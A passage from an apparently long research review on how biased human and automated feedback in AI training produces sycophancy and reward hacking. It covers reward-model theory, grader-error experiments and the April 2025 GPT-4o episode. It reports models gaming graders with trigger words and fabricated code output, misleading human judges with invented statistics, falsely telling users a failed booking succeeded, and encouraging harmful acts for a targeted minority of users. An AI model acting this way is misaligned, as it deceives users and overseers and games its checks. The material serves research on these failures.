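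Similar mathematics applies to best-of-N selection, which leaves the model unchanged. It draws N answers and returns the one with the highest score. This multiplies an answer's probability by N × u^(N−1), where u is the share of the model's answers that score no higher. With N at 8, an answer at the 90th percentile becomes 3.8 times as likely, and a median answer becomes one-sixteenth as likely. A trait becomes more frequent if it is common among the top-ranked answers.

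### Why a count of preferences can mislead

Shapira and colleagues show that a reward model may not favour agreement even when raters usually do. If the votes fit the Bradley–Terry model, the average score gap between agreeing and correcting answers equals the average log-odds over all pairs of one agreeing and one correcting answer, where the log-odds of a pair are ln(votes for agreement / votes for correction).

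Suppose ten agreeing answers each compete with the same correcting answer. Nine of them get 55% of the votes, which gives log-odds of +0.20 each. The tenth gets 5%, which gives −2.94. The average is

(9 × 0.20 − 2.94) / 10 = −0.11

The reward model gives correction the higher score on average, although agreement won nine of the ten comparisons. The votes in this example are tied overall, but the same result can occur when agreement has a majority. If agreement gets 60% of the votes in nine comparisons and 1% in the tenth, it has 54% of all votes, but its average log-odds are still −0.09. Log-odds have no lower limit, so a large enough loss in one comparison can outweigh narrow wins in many others.

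Under stronger pressure, though, the head count can be the better predictor, because the tenth answer can lose only its own small share of the probability while the nine narrow winners keep gaining. Suppose the model in the first example initially agrees 20% of the time, with that probability spread evenly over the ten agreeing answers. Agreement then falls slightly at pressures below about a third, but reaches 38% at a pressure of 5. The result of training depends on all the scores and on the pressure, so neither the head count nor the average log-odds is enough to predict it.

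Votes may also fail to fit the Bradley–Terry model. Shapira and colleagues built an example in which raters mostly prefer the first of three answers to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle. With a fourth answer added, the raters' average log-odds favoured agreement by 0.32, but the best-fitting reward model favoured correction by 0.07.

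They also prove that a large enough preference for agreement produces a score gap in favour of agreement even when the reward model fits the raters' preferences poorly. For example, the raters' average log-odds might equal those of a 60–40 preference for agreement. If all the actual and fitted preferences lie between 10% and 90%, the gap is then guaranteed as long as the fitted percentages are off by less than 3.6 points on average.

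### Measurements on public reward models

The theorems assume unlimited comparisons and a single round of training that runs until it reaches the best policy. Actual reward models learn from limited data, and developers often stop training early. Stopping early leaves the policy closer to where it started, but Xiao and colleagues point out that it still moves towards the same skewed target. Errors in the reward model could push behaviour in either direction.

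Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement, using three public models with about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, all trained on human comparisons. In the test prompts, a user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a language model's first answer. For example, one user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and says they think it can. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers when instructed to support the user and 64 when instructed to be accurate.

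The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. This share was similar for all three reward models, and slightly higher when the user challenged an answer than when the user suggested one. The reward models favoured correction on most prompts, and mild training against them should make a model less sycophantic on those prompts. The net effect depends on the size of the score gaps and on how often the model agreed initially.

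The 30 to 40% may partly reflect style, because answers written to support the user may sound more encouraging and the researchers did not control for tone or length. Some prompts also contain no false belief. In one, the user asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue.

Shapira and colleagues then tested whether the score gaps predicted changes in behaviour. They drew N answers to each prompt from a second language model and kept the highest-scoring one. As N grew, agreement rose on the prompts where agreeing answers had scored higher, and fell on the others. This was partly guaranteed, because the same reward model measured the gaps and picked the answers. But the test does show that gaps measured on answers written on instruction also apply to another model's ordinary answers.

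The second model also agreed more often after reinforcement learning than before it. It was an existing open-source model, so the comparison does not link the increase to the measured gaps. Shapira and colleagues did not train a policy themselves, either to amplify agreement or to test the agreement penalty they derive from their theory.

The measurements also don't show whether the gaps came from raters. A reward model might score agreement higher because its raters did, or because it generalised badly from the answers they saw. The share of prompts could be higher or lower for commercial developers' reward models, which are often much larger and trained on private data.

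### When the assumed model of the rater is wrong

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that only the value of two answers affects a person's choice between them. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, studied how errors in such assumptions cause errors in the inferred reward. They used demonstrations of a task instead of comparisons, but the method is similar. The learner looks for the reward that would make the recorded actions most likely if the person behaved as assumed.

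Hong and colleagues first prove a negative result for actions that vary continuously, such as how hard to press a pedal. For any set of recorded actions, there could be a person who behaves almost exactly as assumed and still leads the learner to infer a badly wrong reward. In their example, actions range from 0 to 1 and the person's true reward favours low ones, but the person greatly overvalues a tiny range around 1. If the only recorded action is 1, the learner infers that the person favours high actions. They think this is unlikely in practice, because the person would have to misjudge exactly the actions that were recorded.

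Their second result is more reassuring. Under an extra condition, the error in the reward stays in proportion to the error in the assumed model:

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence between actual and assumed behaviour

The reward here is a set of numbers, such as the value of reaching a goal. The condition is that the logarithm of each action's probability, plotted against these numbers, curves downwards at a rate of at least c. Roughly, this means that once raising the goal's value has made an action less likely, raising it further never makes that action more likely. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation task that breaks this condition, even though the condition sounds natural.

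They tested the relationship on small grids and in a game where the player lands a spacecraft. Some simulated players were short-sighted, and others misjudged how their actions would turn out. The researchers also recorded ten people playing the landing game, who tended to crash before moving far enough sideways because they did not allow properly for gravity. In every test, the error in the inferred reward shrank as the assumed model came closer to the actual behaviour. However, the learner only had to infer one number each time, either the value of the goal or the position of the landing pad, and there are more ways to get a reward with many parts wrong.

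A reward and its exact opposite are numerically close if both are tiny, yet they rank all policies in opposite orders. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) therefore measure error by how differently two rewards rank policies, rather than by the numerical distance between them. They prove that, by this measure, the standard models of human behaviour cannot guarantee an accurate reward. Arbitrarily small deviations in behaviour, or a slightly wrong discount factor, can produce a large error. Misjudging how randomly a person chooses is harmless, because it only rescales the reward.

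These proofs concern the worst case, so they do not contradict the steady improvement in Hong and colleagues' tests. Simulations in *Human irrationality* (2021) suggest that the kind of mistake matters most. Treating a short-sighted person as merely noisy led to very poor inferences, but assuming the right kind of irrationality to the wrong degree often worked well.

In the 60–40 example, the assumed model leaves out the raters' preference for agreement. It predicts an even vote between two equally good answers, so it wrongly attributes the extra ten points to quality and gives agreement a lead of 0.41. A weaker preference would give a smaller lead, much as in Hong and colleagues' second result. Most of the harm comes in the next step, where training on that lead at a pressure of 5 raises agreement by more than 45 points.

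## Controlled errors in language-model training: when too harsh and too lenient differ

Mathematics and programming suit experiments on biased feedback because researchers know the true reward. A program, the grader, compares a model's final answer with the correct one, or runs the model's code on test cases, and gives a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Training on these rewards is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Researchers can add a chosen error to an accurate grader and measure how much it lowers the model's performance.

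These graders are programs, not people, so the experiments show how a learner responds to a given error but not which errors people make. A lenient grader mostly makes *false positives*, passing wrong answers, and a harsh grader mostly makes *false negatives*, failing correct ones.

### Random errors slow learning

Suppose a grader passes a fraction a of wrong answers and fails a fraction b of correct ones, at random. If r is the true reward, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, then

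expected reward = a + (1 − a − b) × r

If a grader accepts wrong answers at a rate of a = 0.2 and rejects correct ones at a rate of b = 0.1, correct answers earn 0.9 on average and wrong ones 0.2. The gap between them is 1 − a − b, so it shrinks from 1 to 0.7. As long as a + b is below 1, correct answers still earn more, and the model learns in the right direction but more slowly. At exactly 1, both earn the same on average and the model has nothing to learn from. Above 1, wrong answers earn more. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of grader errors, starts from this formula for the gap.

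In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) showed that when the learner normalises scores within a group of answers, the gap in average advantage between correct and wrong answers becomes (1 − a − b) / σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. They conclude that random errors change the speed of learning but not its eventual outcome, and that training with a grader for which 1 − a − b = 0.5 takes roughly twice as many steps as training with a perfect one. When they trained a small model to write Python, its accuracy rose when a + b was below 1 and fell when it was above 1, as predicted.

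A model that learns more slowly may also end up worse, because training runs have a limited length. According to the same theory, the share of wrong answers late in training falls in proportion to 1/t² if the grader never marks a correct answer wrong, but only 1/t if it sometimes does, where t is the number of steps. Reaching 1% errors takes about three times as many steps as reaching 10% in the first case, and ten times as many in the second.

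Random false positives can still do more harm than false negatives. Gupta and Joshi report that with 1 − a − b at 0.3, Rad and colleagues' model scored 14.6 when most errors were false positives and 16.0 when most were false negatives, compared with 20.8 for an accurate grader. This may be because, when most answers are wrong, false positives affect more answers and so add more noise. By the formula for the gap, if 85% of answers are wrong, a grader with a = 0.6 and b = 0.1 gives correct answers a lead of 0.63 standard deviations, and swapping the two rates raises the lead to 0.85.

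### How much random error models tolerate

Some models learn well from very unreliable rewards. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained the language model Qwen-2.5-7B on 57,000 maths problems. They reversed every reward for a random share of the problems, so wrong answers earned 1 and correct ones 0. With 40% of problems reversed, the model's accuracy on MATH-500, a standard test, rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.02%, compared with 75.85% for correct rewards. By the formula, this level of reversal reduces the average reward gap between correct and wrong answers to a fifth of its normal size. Training failed when 50% of problems were reversed.

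Another model, Llama-3.1-8B, collapsed when only 30% of questions were reversed, although the formula still gives a gap of 0.4. Qwen's tolerance may come partly from what it already knew. Gupta and Joshi cite a test that gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a related model, reproduced the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama. Random rewards also raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards, and researchers still disagree about why. A high MATH-500 score is therefore weak evidence that a model learned from its rewards.

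*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) found similar tolerance in programming. Qwen3 8B wrote a group of 16 programs for each task, and with some probability the grader reversed the test results for the whole group. With accurate grading, the model scored 89.0% late in training. It scored within one point of that when up to 20% of groups were reversed, and two points below it at 30%. With only three to six runs per setting, the true losses could be a few points larger. The score dropped sharply when 40% or more of groups were reversed.

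Reversing a whole group turns every advantage into its negative. If this happens with probability p, the average advantage is (1 − 2p) times the correct one, so 60% of the signal remains when p is 20%. Errors that affect individual programs can change the ranking within a group. At a 10% error rate, individual errors lowered the best score from 90.0% to about 86%, while whole-group errors lowered it only to about 89%.

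Plesner and colleagues also replaced the grader with language models that predicted whether each test would pass. With a larger judge, the trained model's best score was 87.1%. With a smaller one, its score peaked at 70.4% and then declined, even as the judge's scores for it rose. Both judges passed more than 90% of the results that deserved to pass, but a larger share of the smaller one's passes were wrong. These are single runs, and the researchers say they did not establish whether models tolerate persistent biases.

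### Consistent errors: delay, plateau or collapse

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested persistent biases directly in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, to work out sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Training ran for 500 steps, with four answers per question and scores normalised within each group of four. They then tested the models on 500 new sums.

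| Grader's error during training | Qwen: correct answers | OLMo: correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Passes half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Fails half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Fails correct answers that use a common formula bracket | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Fails correct answers that lack this bracket | 85.1% | 84.6% |
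| Passes wrong answers within 10% of the truth | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Passes any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Passes any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Consistent false negatives did little lasting harm to Qwen, because it could learn to avoid whatever the grader wrongly rejected. In an extreme test, the grader failed every answer written in English. Qwen switched to Chinese, and OLMo inserted repetitive words that fooled the language detector. Both then learned arithmetic late, a pattern Egashira and colleagues call a delay. OLMo still finished 9 points down with the grader that required the bracket, and 13.5 points down when the grader randomly failed half of the correct answers. A longer run might have closed these gaps, but the experiment doesn't show that.

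Consistent false positives did much more damage. When the word "Certainly" triggered them, the models learned to open with it and then did mostly sensible arithmetic. Soon almost every answer passed, which left no differences within a group to learn from, and progress stopped. When the trigger was "python", the models wrote something that looked like code and made up its output. The grader passed these answers too, and the models lost what ability they had at arithmetic.

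The pattern held over three repeated runs and in a 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo, but not in every model. A Qwen model already trained to follow instructions never wrote "python" during training, so that error did not harm it.

### Why the starting error rate does not predict the damage

Egashira and colleagues explain the difference between the two words by their *conditional advantage*, the average true advantage of the answers that contain a trigger. Suppose 20% of a model's answers are correct. The standard deviation of the true reward is then 0.4, so a correct answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.2) / 0.4 = +2 and a wrong one (0 − 0.2) / 0.4 = −0.5. If 30% of the answers with a certain phrase are correct, the phrase's conditional advantage is

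0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × (−0.5) = +0.25

If only 15% are correct, the value is −0.125. A positive value means that the phrase tends to appear in better answers, so a model that learns to use the phrase also learns some good behavior.

How often the model uses the phrase at the start of training also matters, because training can only reinforce what the model already writes. A phrase that appears in 5% of answers will appear at least once in 19% of groups of four answers, while one that appears in 13% of answers will appear in 43% of groups.

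To test both factors, the researchers trained OLMo 51 times, each time with a grader that passed any answer containing a particular three-word phrase. Four of the results were:

| Phrase that always passes | Frequency at the start | Conditional advantage | True reward at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
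| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |

The first and last phrases were almost equally common, so they gave the grader similar false-positive rates at the start, but one led to a plateau and the other to collapse. With "reason step by", the model ended up repeating its instructions without answering. A grader that passed half of all wrong answers at random made far more errors at the start but lowered OLMo's score by only 6 points.

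"Let me verify" accompanied equally poor answers but was half as common, and it faded from use. One possible explanation is that a rare phrase may not spread before the model learns to do without it, because the phrase's advantage shrinks as the model improves. When 20% of other answers pass, answers with a phrase that always passes earn 0.8 more reward on average. Once the model gets 90% of its sums right, the difference is only 0.1.

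A theory by Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, fits these results. They assume a fixed grader that never fails a correct answer, and show that the share of errors among passing answers grows when

leakage + q × d² > 0

Here q is the current share of errors among passing answers, and d measures how different the changes that favour errors are from the changes that favour correct answers. Leakage is positive if learning to answer correctly instead of failing also pushes the model even more strongly towards the errors, and negative if it pushes the model away from them. When q is small, leakage decides the outcome. When errors are common, the second term, which grows as they spread, can outweigh negative leakage.

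The pass rate can therefore rise while the share of correct answers falls. For example, if the pass rate rises from 50% to 60% while the share of passing answers that are wrong rises from 10% to 30%, correct answers fall from 45% to 42% of the total. Moya and colleagues prove that this decline can't be detected from the grader's verdicts alone, however many there are, because the verdicts would be the same if every passing answer were correct.

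Two further experiments by Egashira and colleagues show that the form of an error can matter more than its frequency. A grader that accepted near misses on only one side of the true answer initially made fewer errors than one that accepted them on both sides, but led to worse results, probably because it pushed the model to overshoot or undershoot. A grader that passed answers containing "python" only half the time did almost no harm. Such answers received an average reward of about 0.5, compared with 1 for correct arithmetic.

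### Errors that nobody planted

Researchers designed the errors in all these experiments except the runs with language models as judges. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined unit tests that really do miss some bugs. Gupta and Joshi report that the tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points but made almost no difference to performance on new problems. The share of wrong programs that passed stayed flat in two model families and declined in a third, even though close to half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs.

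The study attributes this to the tests still separating right from wrong on average, so that a + b is below 1. That cannot be the whole explanation, because a + b was also below 1 at the start for the phrase that made OLMo collapse. Perhaps the missed bugs varied too much between tasks for the models to find a trick that worked on all of them.

Language models used as judges can have weaknesses that are easier to exploit. Gupta and Joshi describe a judge that was easily swayed by stock openings, and 94% of the outputs from the model trained with it were just the words "Thought Process:". With another judge, five of ten training runs on maths problems collapsed, mostly into empty answers. The review concludes that the damage depends less on how often a grader errs than on whether the model can find an error and trigger it repeatedly. The evidence is narrow, since 44 of the 46 studies that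 trained a model used a Qwen model, mostly on mathematics.

### From programs to people

A harsh rater who withholds approval from some good answers resembles a grader with false negatives. If other good answers still earn approval, the learner can move towards those, and performance may suffer little. Its behaviour can still change in ways that a performance score doesn't measure, as when Qwen stopped answering in English. If a rater rejects every answer on a subject, the ratings give the learner nothing to learn from on that subject.

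A rater who overrates answers with a particular feature resembles a grader with false positives, and conditional advantage suggests which features are dangerous. If confident answers tend to be better, rewarding a confident tone would lead to a plateau. Answers that agree with the user may also be better than average across all questions, because users are often right. But when a user states a false belief, every answer that endorses it is wrong, so the conditional advantage of agreeing is as low as it can be. A model could therefore do well overall but collapse on questions where the user is wrong.

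Rewarding even a useful feature can become harmful as training continues. Lv and colleagues rewarded a model only for using phrases from a list of 40, such as "first I need to", without checking its answers. Its accuracy on MATH-500 peaked at 70.21%, close to the result with correct rewards, then declined because the model kept re-examining its reasoning and ran out of space before answering.

People are also less consistent than these graders. A rater who is swayed only occasionally is closer to the "python" grader that worked half the time. A good answer can still score higher than a charming one, but only if the rater can tell them apart.

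False negatives had a mild effect, whereas in the Atari simulation a trainer who became stricter cut performance by up to 98%. Differences between the two kinds of harshness probably explain most of this disagreement. The Atari trainer shrank every reward as the learner improved, so the learner could not recover the lost reward by changing its style. The Atari learner also lacked group normalisation, which cancels any shrinking shared by all the scores for a question.

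A critic alone probably does not explain the Atari losses, because Lv and colleagues' learner also had one and tolerated reversed rewards on 40% of questions. However, the error rate in their experiment stayed constant, so changes in grading did not make the critic's forecasts outdated. This explanation is inferred from experiments that differ in many other ways, including the task and the kind of model. Rerunning the Atari simulation with normalised rewards would test it.

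In the translation experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, the harshest rater did more damage than the generous ones. This also seems to suggest the opposite, but the generous raters kept the translations in the right order, so they gave the program no false positives to exploit.

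## Language models trained on human judgements: experiments and one public failure

Researchers who plant an error in a grader know what the error is, but those who study human raters have to find out which features people overrate, and then whether training on the ratings changes a model's behaviour. Much of this research concerns models agreeing with users, which researchers can test with claims they know to be false.

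### What people reward when they choose an answer

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, made the first large analysis of preference data for sycophancy. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from a public dataset released by the AI company Anthropic, in which crowd workers had chosen the more helpful answer in each pair. The language model GPT-4 compared the answers on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's beliefs. The researchers then fitted the Bradley–Terry model to the workers' choices, calculating the score gap between A and B from these features:

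score gap = α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃

Here φ is +1 if A has more of a feature than B, −1 if it has less and 0 if they are equal, and α is the feature's weight. The formula correctly predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same dataset.

No single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points, enough to turn an even choice into 56 to 44. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the most predictive features, though not always the most predictive. Truthfulness also helped an answer win. These estimates depend on GPT-4's labels, so if GPT-4 mistook confident answers for truthful ones, some of the effect attributed to truthfulness was due to confidence.

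A preference for agreement is a bias only when the user is wrong. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) therefore checked whether the user's claim deserved agreement. They used a language model to grade 41,783 examples from three datasets: the one Sharma and colleagues used, votes from Chatbot Arena, and Community Alignment, which collects choices from people in five countries. The last column of the table below is calculated from the other three.

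| Dataset | Preferred answer agreed more | Both agreed equally | Preferred answer agreed less | Share won by the more agreeable answer, without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 52% |

In the first two datasets, the split is close to the 60–40 preference that training turned into a strong habit in the worked example on reward models. But that example concerned false beliefs, and much of the agreement here was justified. When users made valid factual claims, the more agreeable answer was preferred about 14 percentage points more often than the less agreeable one, in both the Anthropic and the Arena data.

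On false claims about morals or relationships, raters favoured agreement by 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 points in the Anthropic data, but disfavoured it by 2.3 points in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data do not support the simple story that people generally prefer flattery. The averages support this conclusion, but the Arena result is a reason not to rely on averages, since Arena voters favoured agreement even more on these false claims than on valid factual ones.

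Chatbot Arena voters judge answers to their own questions, whereas Anthropic's workers only imagined having written the requests. The difference fits Shapira and colleagues' suspicion that people are most biased when they rate answers to their own questions, but the datasets also cover different subjects and compare different models. The importance of the subject had no consistent effect. The overall margin for agreement rose from 7.8 points at low stakes to 16.3 at high stakes in Chatbot Arena, but fell from 12.5 to 2.9 in the Anthropic data.

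People may also prefer agreeable answers because those answers are better written. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) addressed this by randomly assigning people to agreeable or less agreeable answers. In one experiment, 804 participants read about a conflict in which most people online thought the user was wrong, then read an AI answer that either took the user's side or did not. In another, 800 participants discussed a real conflict of their own with an AI model for eight rounds.

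In both experiments, people rated the agreeable answers about 9% higher in quality, or roughly half a point on a seven-point scale. They also trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. But they also became more certain that they, or the user they read about, were right, and less willing to repair the relationship. Cheng and colleagues' published version (2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 participants in total. These results are good evidence that agreement itself raises people's ratings, at least for advice about personal conflicts, although the researchers did not train a model on the ratings.

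### Training against a model of those choices

Sharma and colleagues also studied what happens when such preferences guide a model. They used the reward model behind Claude 2, an Anthropic chatbot from 2023. The reward model had learned helpfulness from human judgements and harmlessness from AI judgements.

The researchers first drew up to 32 answers from an older Claude model and kept the one that the reward model scored highest. As the number of answers grew, the selected answers less often gave in to a user's wrong suggestion or repeated a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. When the researchers gave the reward model an opening exchange in which the user asked for truthful answers, it selected even less sycophantic ones.

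As Claude 2 was trained with reinforcement learning, it repeated more of its users' mistakes about poems and increasingly adjusted its feedback on a text to whether the user liked the text. Both habits were present before this stage began, so earlier training must have contributed.

The two methods therefore had opposite effects on how often the models repeated mistakes about poems. They started from different models, and reinforcement learning used its own mix of prompts. In theory, a reward model's effect depends on the answers the starting model already gives. This could explain the difference, but Sharma and colleagues did not test it.

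They also wrote 266 prompts in which a user states a misconception. The reward model scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the user above a short correction 95% of the time. When the correction included an explanation, it usually scored higher than the agreeing answer, but for the hardest misconceptions the agreeing answer still scored higher 45% of the time. Crowd workers, who were not allowed to look anything up, also usually chose the explained correction, but less reliably for harder misconceptions.

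The test was deliberately difficult, because each agreeing answer was the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts. The short corrections also lacked detail, so the 95% partly reflects a preference for explanation. Good explanations are worth rewarding, but the same preference can lead to a well-explained false answer being scored above a correct one with little explanation.

### More approval without more correct answers

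Raters' preference for convincing answers matters most when they cannot easily check the facts. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured people's judgements of a model's output before and after its training on two tasks with known correct answers, in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In the first task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote a program.

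For the questions, the researchers used two reward models, one trained on people's ratings of arguments about such stories and the other on Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests, because people in a pilot study had checked programs with only two or three simple tests. This reward's correlation with people's verdicts was 0.59, almost as high as the correlation of those verdicts with each other (0.63).

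The researchers then paid 35 people to judge answers about the stories and 10 students to judge the programs. Judges had three minutes per answer and ten minutes per program, and earned more for correct verdicts.

| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Wrong verdicts, before → after | Wrong outputs that judges accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
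| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. For the last column, the researchers used only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rise came from how the model presented its wrong answers. In one example, the trained model supported a wrong answer with invented statistics, which the judge cited as a reason for agreeing. Judges did not seem to try less hard after the model was trained, since they still used the full three minutes on the questions and spent slightly longer on the programs.

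Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on correctness. Those models gave more correct answers, and judges accepted their wrong answers far less often. This suggests that the flawed rewards, rather than reinforcement learning alone, caused the problem.

However, the experiment had a serious weakness. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the training code cut the stories so short that 86 to 88% of the questions could not be answered from what remained. The reward models did not receive the stories at all. A model trained this way can raise its score by arguing better, but has little chance to learn which answer is right.

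Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the Chatbot Arena reward, but restored the stories, switched to a newer model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%. When they kept the newer model but cut the stories again, it learned little, though its accuracy did not fall. The researchers lacked the computing power to repeat the other two cases. They also did not repeat the human evaluation, so it is unknown whether people would still accept more of the corrected model's wrong answers.

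*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, was published with a reply in which Wen and colleagues say that training software commonly cuts long texts. They withheld the story from the reward model trained on ratings of arguments because real raters have no time to check long texts. That fairly describes some rating work, but this justification limits the result to cases where neither the model nor the rater can find the truth. When both could find it, a reward based on human votes improved accuracy by 23 points.

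Human feedback can reward length in the same way. Wen and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Singhal and colleagues, who trained a model against a reward model fitted to people's upvotes on the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. The trained model wrote longer but worse answers. Wen and colleagues also cite research in which people approved flawed answers because the answers sounded assertive.

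### Training on users' approval

Paid raters usually judge other people's conversations. Chatbot companies can also collect ratings from users through thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. This feedback is free and plentiful, but users may rate an answer highly because it pleases them, and they often rate it before they know whether it was good.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on this kind of approval. Other language models played the users, so the experiment measured how a model responds to such feedback, not how often real people give it. The main model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, had already received safety training, and in most settings it rarely gave harmful answers at the start.

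In one setting, users wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and rewarded encouragement. After a few rounds of training, the model encouraged them. In another, the model tried to book a ticket for the user and the booking failed. Users disliked hearing about the error, and training made the model less likely to mention it and more likely to claim falsely that the booking had succeeded. The model already agreed often with users' political views, and after training it did so more often.

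The researchers then reduced the share of users who rewarded harmful encouragement to 2%. The trained model still gave those users harmful encouragement, but answered nearly everyone else appropriately. Each conversation included a description of the user, so the model could learn a separate response for the 2%, and other users' ratings did not dilute the bias within that group. If everyone had rated the same answers, a bias in 2% of raters would barely have shifted the pooled preference.

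Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change after training. When only 2% of users gave harmful feedback, the trained model scored the same as the original. These tests average over ordinary prompts, so they are unlikely to detect behavior that depends on a rare type of user.

Real users sometimes reward potentially harmful conversations. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined people's conversations with Claude for what it calls disempowerment, in which an AI distorts a person's beliefs, values or actions. Users rated conversations with this potential more highly than average. They gave below-average ratings to some conversations that showed signs the harm had already happened, such as regret over a message Claude had drafted.

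The most common way Claude could distort users' beliefs was by agreeing with them too readily. Severe cases made up only 0.076% of 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. Something other than the agreement itself may explain the higher ratings of such conversations. People who seek reassurance may give more thumbs-up in general, and people who rate conversations may differ from those who don't. Still, the ratings and the randomised experiments by Cheng and colleagues together make it plausible that user approval favours sycophancy outside the laboratory.

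### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

This problem occurred in a public product when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model that many people were then using in its chatbot, ChatGPT. The new version, released on 24 and 25 April 2025, flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. On 2 May, it gave more detail about the training in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed how the model used memories of earlier conversations, and given it more recent data. Each change had looked useful when tested separately, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

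OpenAI's tests before release missed the problem for several reasons:

- Its standard tests of behaviour gave good results, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy.
- In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new model. OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so the trial probably shared the bias of the new training reward.
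- Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because the trial results were positive, and later called this the wrong decision.

On the night of Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI promised to test future models for sycophancy before release and to let behavioural problems block a release even when user trials look good. It also planned to give more weight to expert testers' impressions and users' long-term satisfaction.

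The episode shows that a combination of changes, including a reward based on user ratings, can make a widely used model more sycophantic. How much the ratings contributed is unclear, because OpenAI changed several things at once and neither account reports the effect of removing only the new reward. The memory changes are another plausible cause, since OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases.

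### How sycophantic newer models are

In 2023, Sharma and colleagues tested five chatbots. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions when a user doubted its answer, and a wrong suggestion from the user lowered Llama 2's accuracy by up to 27%. In 2025, Cheng and colleagues tested 11 newer models on personal advice. The models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In online disputes where readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

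Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models in 2026, including GPT-5.2, Claude 4.6 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They used 3,298 prompts designed to elicit agreement and counted how often each model failed to challenge a claim that needed correction. An AI grader scored the answers and matched the majority verdict of three human graders on 92% of a sample.

Failure rates ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%, so chatbots are no longer all strongly sycophantic. The tests in 2023, 2025 and 2026 measured different behaviour, so their percentages do not form a trend. The 2026 results also exclude models released late in the year.

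Adding a one-paragraph profile that matched the user made all 14 models more sycophantic. The failure rate rose by 7 points on average, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else made little difference. This supports OpenAI's suspicion about memory, although the profiles were artificial and more explicit than the memories a chatbot might have. The models failed 34.2% of the time on average when the user seemed unwilling to hear disagreement, compared with 14.0% when the user seemed open-minded. People in the preference data also favoured agreement more strongly when the user seemed closed to disagreement.

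### Separating rater bias from other causes

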